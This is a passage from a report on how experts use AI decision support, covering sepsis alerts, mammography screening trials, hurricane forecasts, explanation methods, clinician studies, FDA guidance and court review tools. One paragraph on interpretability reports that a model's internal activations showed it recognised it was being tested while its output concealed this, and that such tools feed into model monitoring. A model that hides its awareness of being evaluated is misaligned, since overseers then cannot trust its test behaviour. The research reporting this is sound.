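| Patients with the condition | 50 | 10 |
| True alarms | 40 | 8 |
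| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 30% | 7% |

The vendor could truthfully quote the same AUC to both hospitals, because the AUC doesn't depend on how common the condition is. For 30% of its alarms to be true, the second hospital would have to cut its false alarms from 99 to about 19, which means a specificity of 98%. It could raise the cut-off, but it would then probably find fewer than eight of its ten patients with the condition.

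Sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals, as the second version of Epic's model shows. Epic began work on it in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. It was released in 2022 with an international consensus definition of sepsis, known as Sepsis-3, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients.

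Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the sites, they set each site's cut-off so that the model found 60% of the patients with sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that finds 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
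| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Alarms were right more often at MetroHealth than at Michigan, even though MetroHealth had the smallest share of patients with sepsis and so, going by the previous example, should have had the least reliable alarms. The model was better at telling patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better for sepsis that begins before the patient arrives than for sepsis that develops during a complicated hospital stay. The specialist centres in Michigan and Oregon had more of these harder cases.

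A hospital also can't safely copy another hospital's cut-off. With Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have found fewer than 60% of Michigan's patients with sepsis.

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. But staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count by then, because Epic considers the scores unreliable in such cases. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

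By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Silent trials

Wong and colleagues measured the new model's accuracy while clinicians at the four sites were already receiving its alerts, which can distort the result. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts these orders can therefore help a patient meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the model then appears to have predicted the case. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change significantly after the new version arrived, so the distortion was probably small.

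In a silent trial, nobody sees the alerts, so they can't influence treatment. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals that was considering the new version of Epic's sepsis model. They trained the model on about 250,000 of the group's own encounters from 2023. It then scored patients every 15 minutes during 198,494 encounters in 2024, while the software hid the scores from clinicians.

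The model's AUC depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance. Two hospitals that report different AUCs for the same model may have defined sepsis differently.

The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of these involved sepsis. Patients who are plainly well enough to leave are easy to rank below sick ones. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that wants the model mainly for admitted patients should go by the lower figure.

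Dutta and colleagues also calculated how much work the alarms would create for staff. At one possible cut-off, the model found 82% of the patients with sepsis, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. Only 11% of the alarms were right, so staff would have to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. The hospitals could decide whether the alarms were worth that effort before any nurse had to respond to one. But a silent trial can't show whether nurses and doctors would respond, or whether patients would benefit if they did.

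Hospitals can't always run a silent trial. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently, but their sites already depended on the alerts for patient care. After the switch, they kept the old version running silently, which let them compare the two.

### Testing the expert together with the system

An accurate system does not necessarily make the expert who uses it more accurate, as Goh and colleagues' trial of GPT-4 showed. The system's accuracy figure does not indicate which cases the expert would have got right without it, or when they would give up a right answer to follow it.

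Experts may also miss something because the system hasn't marked it. In a study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A test of the AI alone would have shown that it missed these cancers, but not that readers would have found most of them on their own.

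The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in this small study, so we can't infer from the fall how many cancers a real screening programme would miss. Reader studies generally have this weakness, because they need many difficult cases to give a clear answer and the readers know that no patient's treatment depends on their decision. Such studies are most useful for finding out how experts respond to a system's mistakes before it reaches patients.

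If no expert reviews the output, the system's own accuracy is the right thing to test. Sánchez cites a trial in which a system examined 900 people with diabetes for eye damage, with no specialist checking its readings. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, which met the targets the researchers had set in advance for the FDA.

### The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested radiologists and AI together in ordinary screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists, then followed them for two years. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much in other ways. In the German programme, radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the examinations they read with it may have differed from those they read without it.

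The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which reduced the number of readings by 44%.

The researchers first checked safety in 80,033 of the women. Radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference could have been chance, but there was no sign that they were finding fewer cancers with AI. In the full trial, the increase was clear:

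| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening can find more cancers without improving, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman. Finding one of these, known as overdiagnosis, exposes her to treatment she doesn't need. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. These include cancers that the readers missed.

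*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results. The trial had a non-inferiority design, which means that the researchers wanted to rule out a result more than 20% worse than standard reading. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed the test.

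The interval also includes 1, so the apparent 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the fall a clinically relevant improvement, but the data can't establish that. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). These counts are encouraging, but the researchers report them only descriptively.

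With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some might have become dangerous later, in which case finding them early helped, but others may have been overdiagnosed. The higher sensitivity can't show how many were which. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening, so it rises with every extra cancer they find, including harmless ones.

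*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers suggest a genuine benefit, because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That inference is reasonable given the type of tumour, but none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI also tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. The software has already changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older version to 87.1%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. In MASAI, two radiologists read the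 exams with the top score, so with the newer version they would both read more of the cancers that screening already finds. The newer version may do little for the cancers that screening misses.

Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* recommends that screening programmes using AI continuously track how many women they recall, how many of those have cancer, and how many interval cancers appear. If a new scanner or software version makes the AI less reliable, recall figures can change within weeks, but interval cancers take up to two years to appear.

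### Monitoring in public: hurricane forecasts

A weather model is much easier to monitor in use than a medical one. Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, and their forecasts don't affect where the storm goes, whereas a sepsis alert can change both the patient's treatment and the diagnosis in the record.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, in a test on storms from 2023 and 2024, the company's cyclone model made three-day forecasts that were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the US National Hurricane Center began to use AI models in late June 2025, and in 2026 it added DeepMind's to some of the model blends its forecasters consult. The model has therefore had two seasons of live testing.

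The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts in 2026, up to 6 September, by as much as 30% at five days. It also beat the official forecasts at most time ranges in 2025. Its 2026 forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones, and the center's own blend of models, HCCA, did best. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled the figures. DeepMind lists a James Franklin as a co-author of its paper, but the forecasts and the storms' paths are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

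The official forecasters use DeepMind's model as one of their sources, so the comparison is also between assisted experts and the AI alone. The experts had a larger average error in predicting a storm's path, and part of the gap is deliberate. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, and officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. Forecasters therefore wait to see whether a shift lasts before they fully adopt it, accepting some loss of accuracy for a steadier forecast.

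A model can have a small average error even if its forecasts are erratic. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error in predicting the storm's path, but its forecasts jumped around before they settled on a shift to the east. The official forecast moved east gradually and, in Franklin's judgement, homed in on the right path sooner. That may have mattered more than the average error to the people deciding whether to issue warnings.

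A model can also be excellent at one task and poor at another. In 2025 the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' paths about as well as DeepMind's, but predicted their strength less accurately than a simple estimate from past climate records. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error in strength to a third when they applied it to the 2025 storms. They still have to show that it works equally well on new storms.

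Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October 2026, produced a similar split. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted early on that the storm would reach the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially pointed towards Louisiana. The center's blended forecast was better on the storm's strength. A forecaster who knows this record can rely on the AI more for the path than for the strength.

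Forecasters have come to accept the model because of its record, even though they can't fully explain its success. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that depending on it "makes us a little uncomfortable", because forecasters like to know why an answer is right. DeepMind's own researchers don't fully understand how the model predicts a storm's strength so well from such coarse data.

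## Explaining the system's outputs

Hurricane forecasters came to accept an AI model because of its record, but a doctor can't tell from a system's record whether its advice is wrong for a particular patient. An explanation gives her information about the reasons for that advice. Developers provide explanations partly to win experts' trust and partly to help them notice mistakes, and an explanation can do one without the other.

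### How developers produce explanations

For systems that analyse images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most affected the output. One method is to cover a small patch of the image, record how far the probability the system assigns to its finding falls, and repeat for every patch. If covering part of the left lung reduces the probability of pneumonia from 80% to 30%, that part gets a bright colour. A faster method, Grad-CAM, calculates which of the network's internal features would raise the probability most if they were slightly stronger, and marks where they occur in the image.

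For other patient data, the equivalent explanation gives each measurement a weight. A common method called SHAP adds the measurements one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose a sepsis model gives a typical patient a risk of 10%. Adding only this patient's high lactate level raises the risk to 20%, adding only her age raises it to 14%, and adding both raises it to 30%.

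| Order | Change from lactate (points) | Change from age (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | +10 | +10 |
| Age first | +16 | +4 |
| Average | +13 | +7 |

The two weights add up to the 20 points that separate this patient from a typical one. The weights describe only the model, so the weight of 13 doesn't mean that lowering her lactate would make her safer.

A system can also show similar past cases. It converts each image into a list of numbers, finds the stored images with the closest numbers, and displays them with their confirmed diagnoses. A doctor can judge whether the cases look alike, though the system may have matched them on something irrelevant, such as the lighting.

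Another approach is to explain outputs using concepts the profession already has. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained on images in which dermatologists had marked the features that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. The system labels the features it detects in a new image and shows where they are.

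Language models can cite documents in support of an answer or write out their reasoning. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the text becomes part of the model's input, while reasoning written afterwards can only justify an answer the model has already given. Some systems also display their confidence (see *When and how advice is shown to the expert*).

### Faithful explanations and persuasive ones

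An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the system arrived at its output, and persuasive if it makes people more willing to accept that output. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people trusted genuine explanations about as much as placebo explanations that contained no useful information.

Experts' opinions of an explanation are also a poor predictor of its effect on their decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* had 86 intensive care doctors choose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. The AI's suggestions influenced the doses, but explaining them by showing the weights of the most important measurements did not increase that influence. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to have changed their prescriptions because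 of them.

Feature weights can mislead when measurements are correlated. Afroogh and colleagues note that an explanation can make a model appear to depend on race when it depends on age, because the two are linked in the data. They also cite Turpin and colleagues, who argue that language models' written reasoning often fails to capture how they reached their answers. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026), some products show users only a summary of that reasoning by a smaller model, or brief labels such as "analysing".

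Researchers have therefore tried to read the model's internal state directly. This state consists of activations, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The reconstruction fails unless the description carries information about the activation. But the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where its activations encoded that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

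That work comes from Anthropic, whose interpretability team long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a shift towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving more practical. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Developers currently use the tools to audit and monitor models, but a doctor can't yet use them to check a diagnosis.

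### Making wrong answers cheaper to detect

An explanation can help an expert even if it isn't faithful to how the system reached its answer. A mathematician, for example, can check a proof regardless of how the system found it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that few explanations do.

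Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the probability that the AI is wrong, *r* is the share of its errors that a check would reveal, *L* is the loss from an undetected error and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a tax adviser's system is wrong in 10% of cases, a check reveals 80% of the errors, and each undetected error costs her 50 minutes later. A check then saves her 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 minutes on average. If it takes 6 minutes, she does better to accept the answer. An explanation that cuts the check to 2 minutes makes it worth doing, while one that takes 6 minutes to read changes nothing.

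The formula also implies that explanations must become quicker to check as systems improve. If the adviser's system were wrong in only 2% of cases, a check would save her 48 seconds on average, so even the 2-minute check would no longer be worthwhile.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, to check an explanation for a reading comprehension answer, people had to read the passage anyway. The researchers tested this in five experiments in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce overreliance in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, because checking the AI's answer was much less work than solving the maze. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand.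 People also overrelied less when a right answer earned them more money.

A maze suits this approach unusually well because anyone can follow a suggested route and see whether it crosses a wall. But a highlighted patch of lung doesn't settle whether the patient has pneumonia. The radiologist still has to interpret the patch, which was already her job.

### Experiments with clinicians

Several studies have measured whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians. Chanda and colleagues tested 76 dermatologists, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested 101 radiologists. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) includes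 figures for 35 neurosurgeons.

| Clinicians | Without AI | With the AI's answer | With answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Dermatologists | Not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Radiologists, list of diagnoses | Baseline | +5.0 points | +2.5 points |
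| Radiologists, step-by-step reasoning | Baseline | +5.0 points | +12.2 points |

The hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. They assessed two cases without AI and six with it, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. For three of the six AI cases, the researchers used deliberately biased models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

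The biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps' apparent benefit of 2.3 points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). In the pneumonia example, the heatmap accurately showed that the system had a bad reason for its advice, and clinicians could see at a glance that the colours lay outside the lungs. But they also had to realise what this meant, and many apparently did not. The confidence interval does not rule out a useful benefit, and the study did not test whether training in reading heatmaps would help.

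For the neurosurgeons, the AI's answer alone brought 5.2 of the 6 points they gained. The explanation added less than one.

The dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose by 2.8 points when they saw the features the system had detected. Thirty-four did better with the explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. They diagnosed the same 16 images first with the plain AI and then with the explanations, so a second look may account for part of the gain. Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and found that their gaze stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system or the lesion was complex, which suggests that checking takes more mental effort in the cases where it matters most.

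The study of radiologists found the largest gain. The radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

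GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (right in 80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). When the researchers looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference. When they analysed all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the results still favoured reasoning. The 12.2 points nevertheless combine the effects of the explanation and of better advice.

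The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise errors. Their figures for how often radiologists followed GPT-4 support this only in comparison with the list of five:

| GPT-4's output | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
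| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice about as often when it came with step-by-step reasoning as when it came with a very brief explanation or none. With the step-by-step reasoning, they accepted correct diagnoses more readily, even when the reasoning was wrong, which looks more like persuasion than careful checking. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made its errors on different cases in each format. A list of five possible diagnoses did the most harm when its first suggestion was wrong, perhaps because the list seemed complete and discouraged radiologists from thinking of other diagnoses.

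Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or familiar medical concepts improved both clinicians' opinions and their decisions. Heatmaps and other attribution methods more often improved opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear. The reviewers call this evidence "methodologically fragile", but it fits the idea that an explanation is more useful when it gives doctors something they already know how to judge.

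### Reasoning and evidence that people can check

The same kind of explanation can help with one task and not with another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw a written explanation or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation.

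Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them:

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
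| Answer and explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. One possible reason is that readers can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question, whereas they have to go back to the puzzle to check a description of a visual pattern. The researchers did not measure the effort of checking, so this is a guess, and the weaker results with expert explanations show that putting reasons into words isn't enough. Each group had only 20 people. None of them answered the logic questions without AI, so the study can't show whether people with explanations did better than they would have done alone.

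Citations give people something outside the system to check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online workers assess eight factual claims with an AI that got half of them wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each prediction on the same screen, then either use the prediction or ask for more research. They used 73.4% of the right predictions and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and written explanations did not significantly change these rates. They reported relying on the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than on any other source.

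Participants read less when they were given a written explanation. Of those without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. A summary can save time, but people who rely on it may skip the reading that would have exposed its mistakes. Some participants also found a document more credible because it contained statistics, although the researchers had removed the names of all sources. Because everyone had access to the documents, the experiment shows that people used the evidence but not how much it improved their decisions.

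A system can also explain its advice by showing the separate assessment it made from each kind of data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some also saw the AI's assessment from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether the two assessments agreed or not. People followed the advice more often when they saw the assessments agree, whether or not the advice was right, but seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions.

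In ordinary use, agreement between two kinds of evidence often makes an answer more likely to be right, so the participants' assumption was reasonable. But they did not use the disagreements, which could be a valuable warning in a real system. The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

### The case against relying on explanations

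In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision. A heatmap shows which region of an image affected the output, but not which feature of that region mattered. Doctors tend to assume that the system used the same sign they would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation instead.

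Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, go further and argue that a faithful account of a complex model's millions of calculations is too complicated for a doctor to use, while a version simple enough to use no longer represents what the model did. If a simple account were completely faithful, the developer could use it in place of the original model. The researchers would rather have experts test systems systematically and certify those that work. Medicine already does this with drugs. Doctors have used paracetamol safely for decades, although nobody fully understands how it works.

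Lack and colleagues object to written reasoning in particular, because it resembles human thought and may lead people to believe the system understands as an expert does. They want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. The results from the law school questions are evidence against such a general ban, since the reasoning there helped people correct errors as well as accept answers.

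The dilemma is also less serious if an explanation only has to help with one output. A doctor can read the guideline that a system cites and check whether it supports the recommendation without understanding the model's calculations. Afroogh and colleagues criticize explanations added to opaque models, and exclude models simple enough to understand directly. For example, a short risk score might add points for age and blood pressure, and that calculation is itself the explanation.

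Even if validation shows that a system is right 95% of the time, a doctor still has to decide whether to overrule it for a particular patient. Certification makes sense for drugs partly because doctors then watch how each patient responds, but they often get no such feedback on a diagnosis. However, heatmaps, the most common explanation for images, have so far done little to help doctors recognise the cases a system gets wrong.

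The case for heatmaps is stronger when developers use them. A developer who examines hundreds of heatmaps and sees that a pneumonia model keeps responding to bones can correct the model before a hospital uses it. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept this use, and Afroogh and colleagues also consider explanations useful for finding a model's faults.

### Independent review under US law

US law gives the expert's ability to check a recommendation a formal role. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, and so escapes FDA regulation of devices, if it meets four conditions:

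- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

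The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. For the last condition, it recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used to develop it and how it performed in validation. The professional should also learn which patients the software is for and whether important information about her patient is missing. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, because she would have no time for a review. In the 2022 version, the FDA expected software to offer several options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

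Adding a heatmap can't exempt an X-ray system, because the first condition excludes software that analyses images. But the exemption rests on the assumption Jabbour and colleagues tested, that professionals who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is bad. Software that recommends a drug and quotes the relevant guideline gives them a better chance of doing so than a heatmap does, because they can compare the quoted passage with the patient's record.

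The law requires that the expert be able to review the basis for the system's output, but it can't ensure that she does. Warren's participants had the documents next to the answer and up to five minutes for each claim, and nearly all of them opened at least one document. Users of Google's AI summaries of search results have to leave the page to check them, and Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1% click through to verify the summary.

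## When and how advice is shown to the expert

An expert who can check a system's advice may still not do it, and what she does depends partly on when the advice appears. Software can deliver the advice in four ways:

| Arrangement | What the expert does | Time | Independence of her judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | Reads the case with the advice beside it, then decides | One decision per case | Low, because the advice can steer what she looks for |
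| Judgement first | Records an answer, sees the advice, then keeps or changes the answer | Two decisions per case | Full for the recorded answer |
| Advice on request | Opens the advice if she wants it | Extra time only when she asks | Full when she doesn't ask |
| Alert | Works alone until the software interrupts | Depends on the number of alarms | Full until the alert |

### Advice before or after a first judgement

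People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, a bias called anchoring. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) looked for this effect in 19 veterinary radiologists, who saw an AI tool's findings either at the start or after making a provisional decision. Those who decided first rated the advice as less useful.

In the GPT-4 trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 3 points higher than those who answered first, but the difference could have been due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Clinicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first. This difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant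 when the researchers left out six clinicians who had not followed the instructions.

These results favour showing advice first, but GPT-4 also diagnosed better than the unassisted clinicians. If the AI were weaker than the expert, the same influence would do harm.

When the clinician answered first, her answer also influenced the AI's. Developers could prevent this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives her answer.

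Recording a first judgement doesn't stop the advice from influencing the final one. *Weight of advice* measures this influence:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave AI advice an average weight of 0.51, meaning they moved about halfway from their first estimate to the AI's. For example, a pathologist who first estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous would settle on about 50% if the AI's estimate is 60%. The paper treats this as anchoring, but moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert. The advice had more influence under time pressure, which is more worrying because having less time doesn't make the AI more reliable.

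Several radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they choose to read the X-ray and form a preliminary diagnosis before consulting the AI, then return to the image to compare. Patients may prefer this order too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, an experiment with imaginary consultations, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor consulted it only after making an independent assessment.

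### Advice beside the case: default judgments in Los Angeles

Showing advice from the start can work well if the expert can check it quickly. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases. When a defendant does not respond, the plaintiff can win by default judgment, so court staff have to find the faults in the plaintiff's documents. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

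*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, defects should have prevented judgment, and in 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount. The paper also describes an assistant built on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant extracts relevant quotes and tables, discards any that the software can't find in the original file, and recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The reviewer sees the recommendation with its quotes and can open the page they come from.

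The researchers tested it on 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then up to 10 minutes for each of 12 cases. They randomly chose which students saw the recommendations.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
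| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. Assisted students sometimes followed wrong advice on cases that an unassisted student had judged correctly, but they more often followed correct advice on cases that an unassisted student had judged wrongly. This was because the AI was usually right and the students caught most of its mistakes. Assisted students also scored slightly higher than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences may be due to chance.

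Much of the improvement came from fewer unfounded objections to valid cases. The results for real defects varied by type. Students caught 17 of the 18 requests that were inconsistent with the complaint when they had the assistant, but only 11 without it. They caught 12 of the 19 cases with a defect in the debtor's address with the assistant and 13 without it. A missed defect can cost a defendant part of their wages, so the court would need to test the assistant on more defective cases before relying on it.

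Court staff might benefit more than the students did. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. But staff have less than half as much time as the students had, so they might accept recommendations without opening the quotes.

### Cognitive forcing

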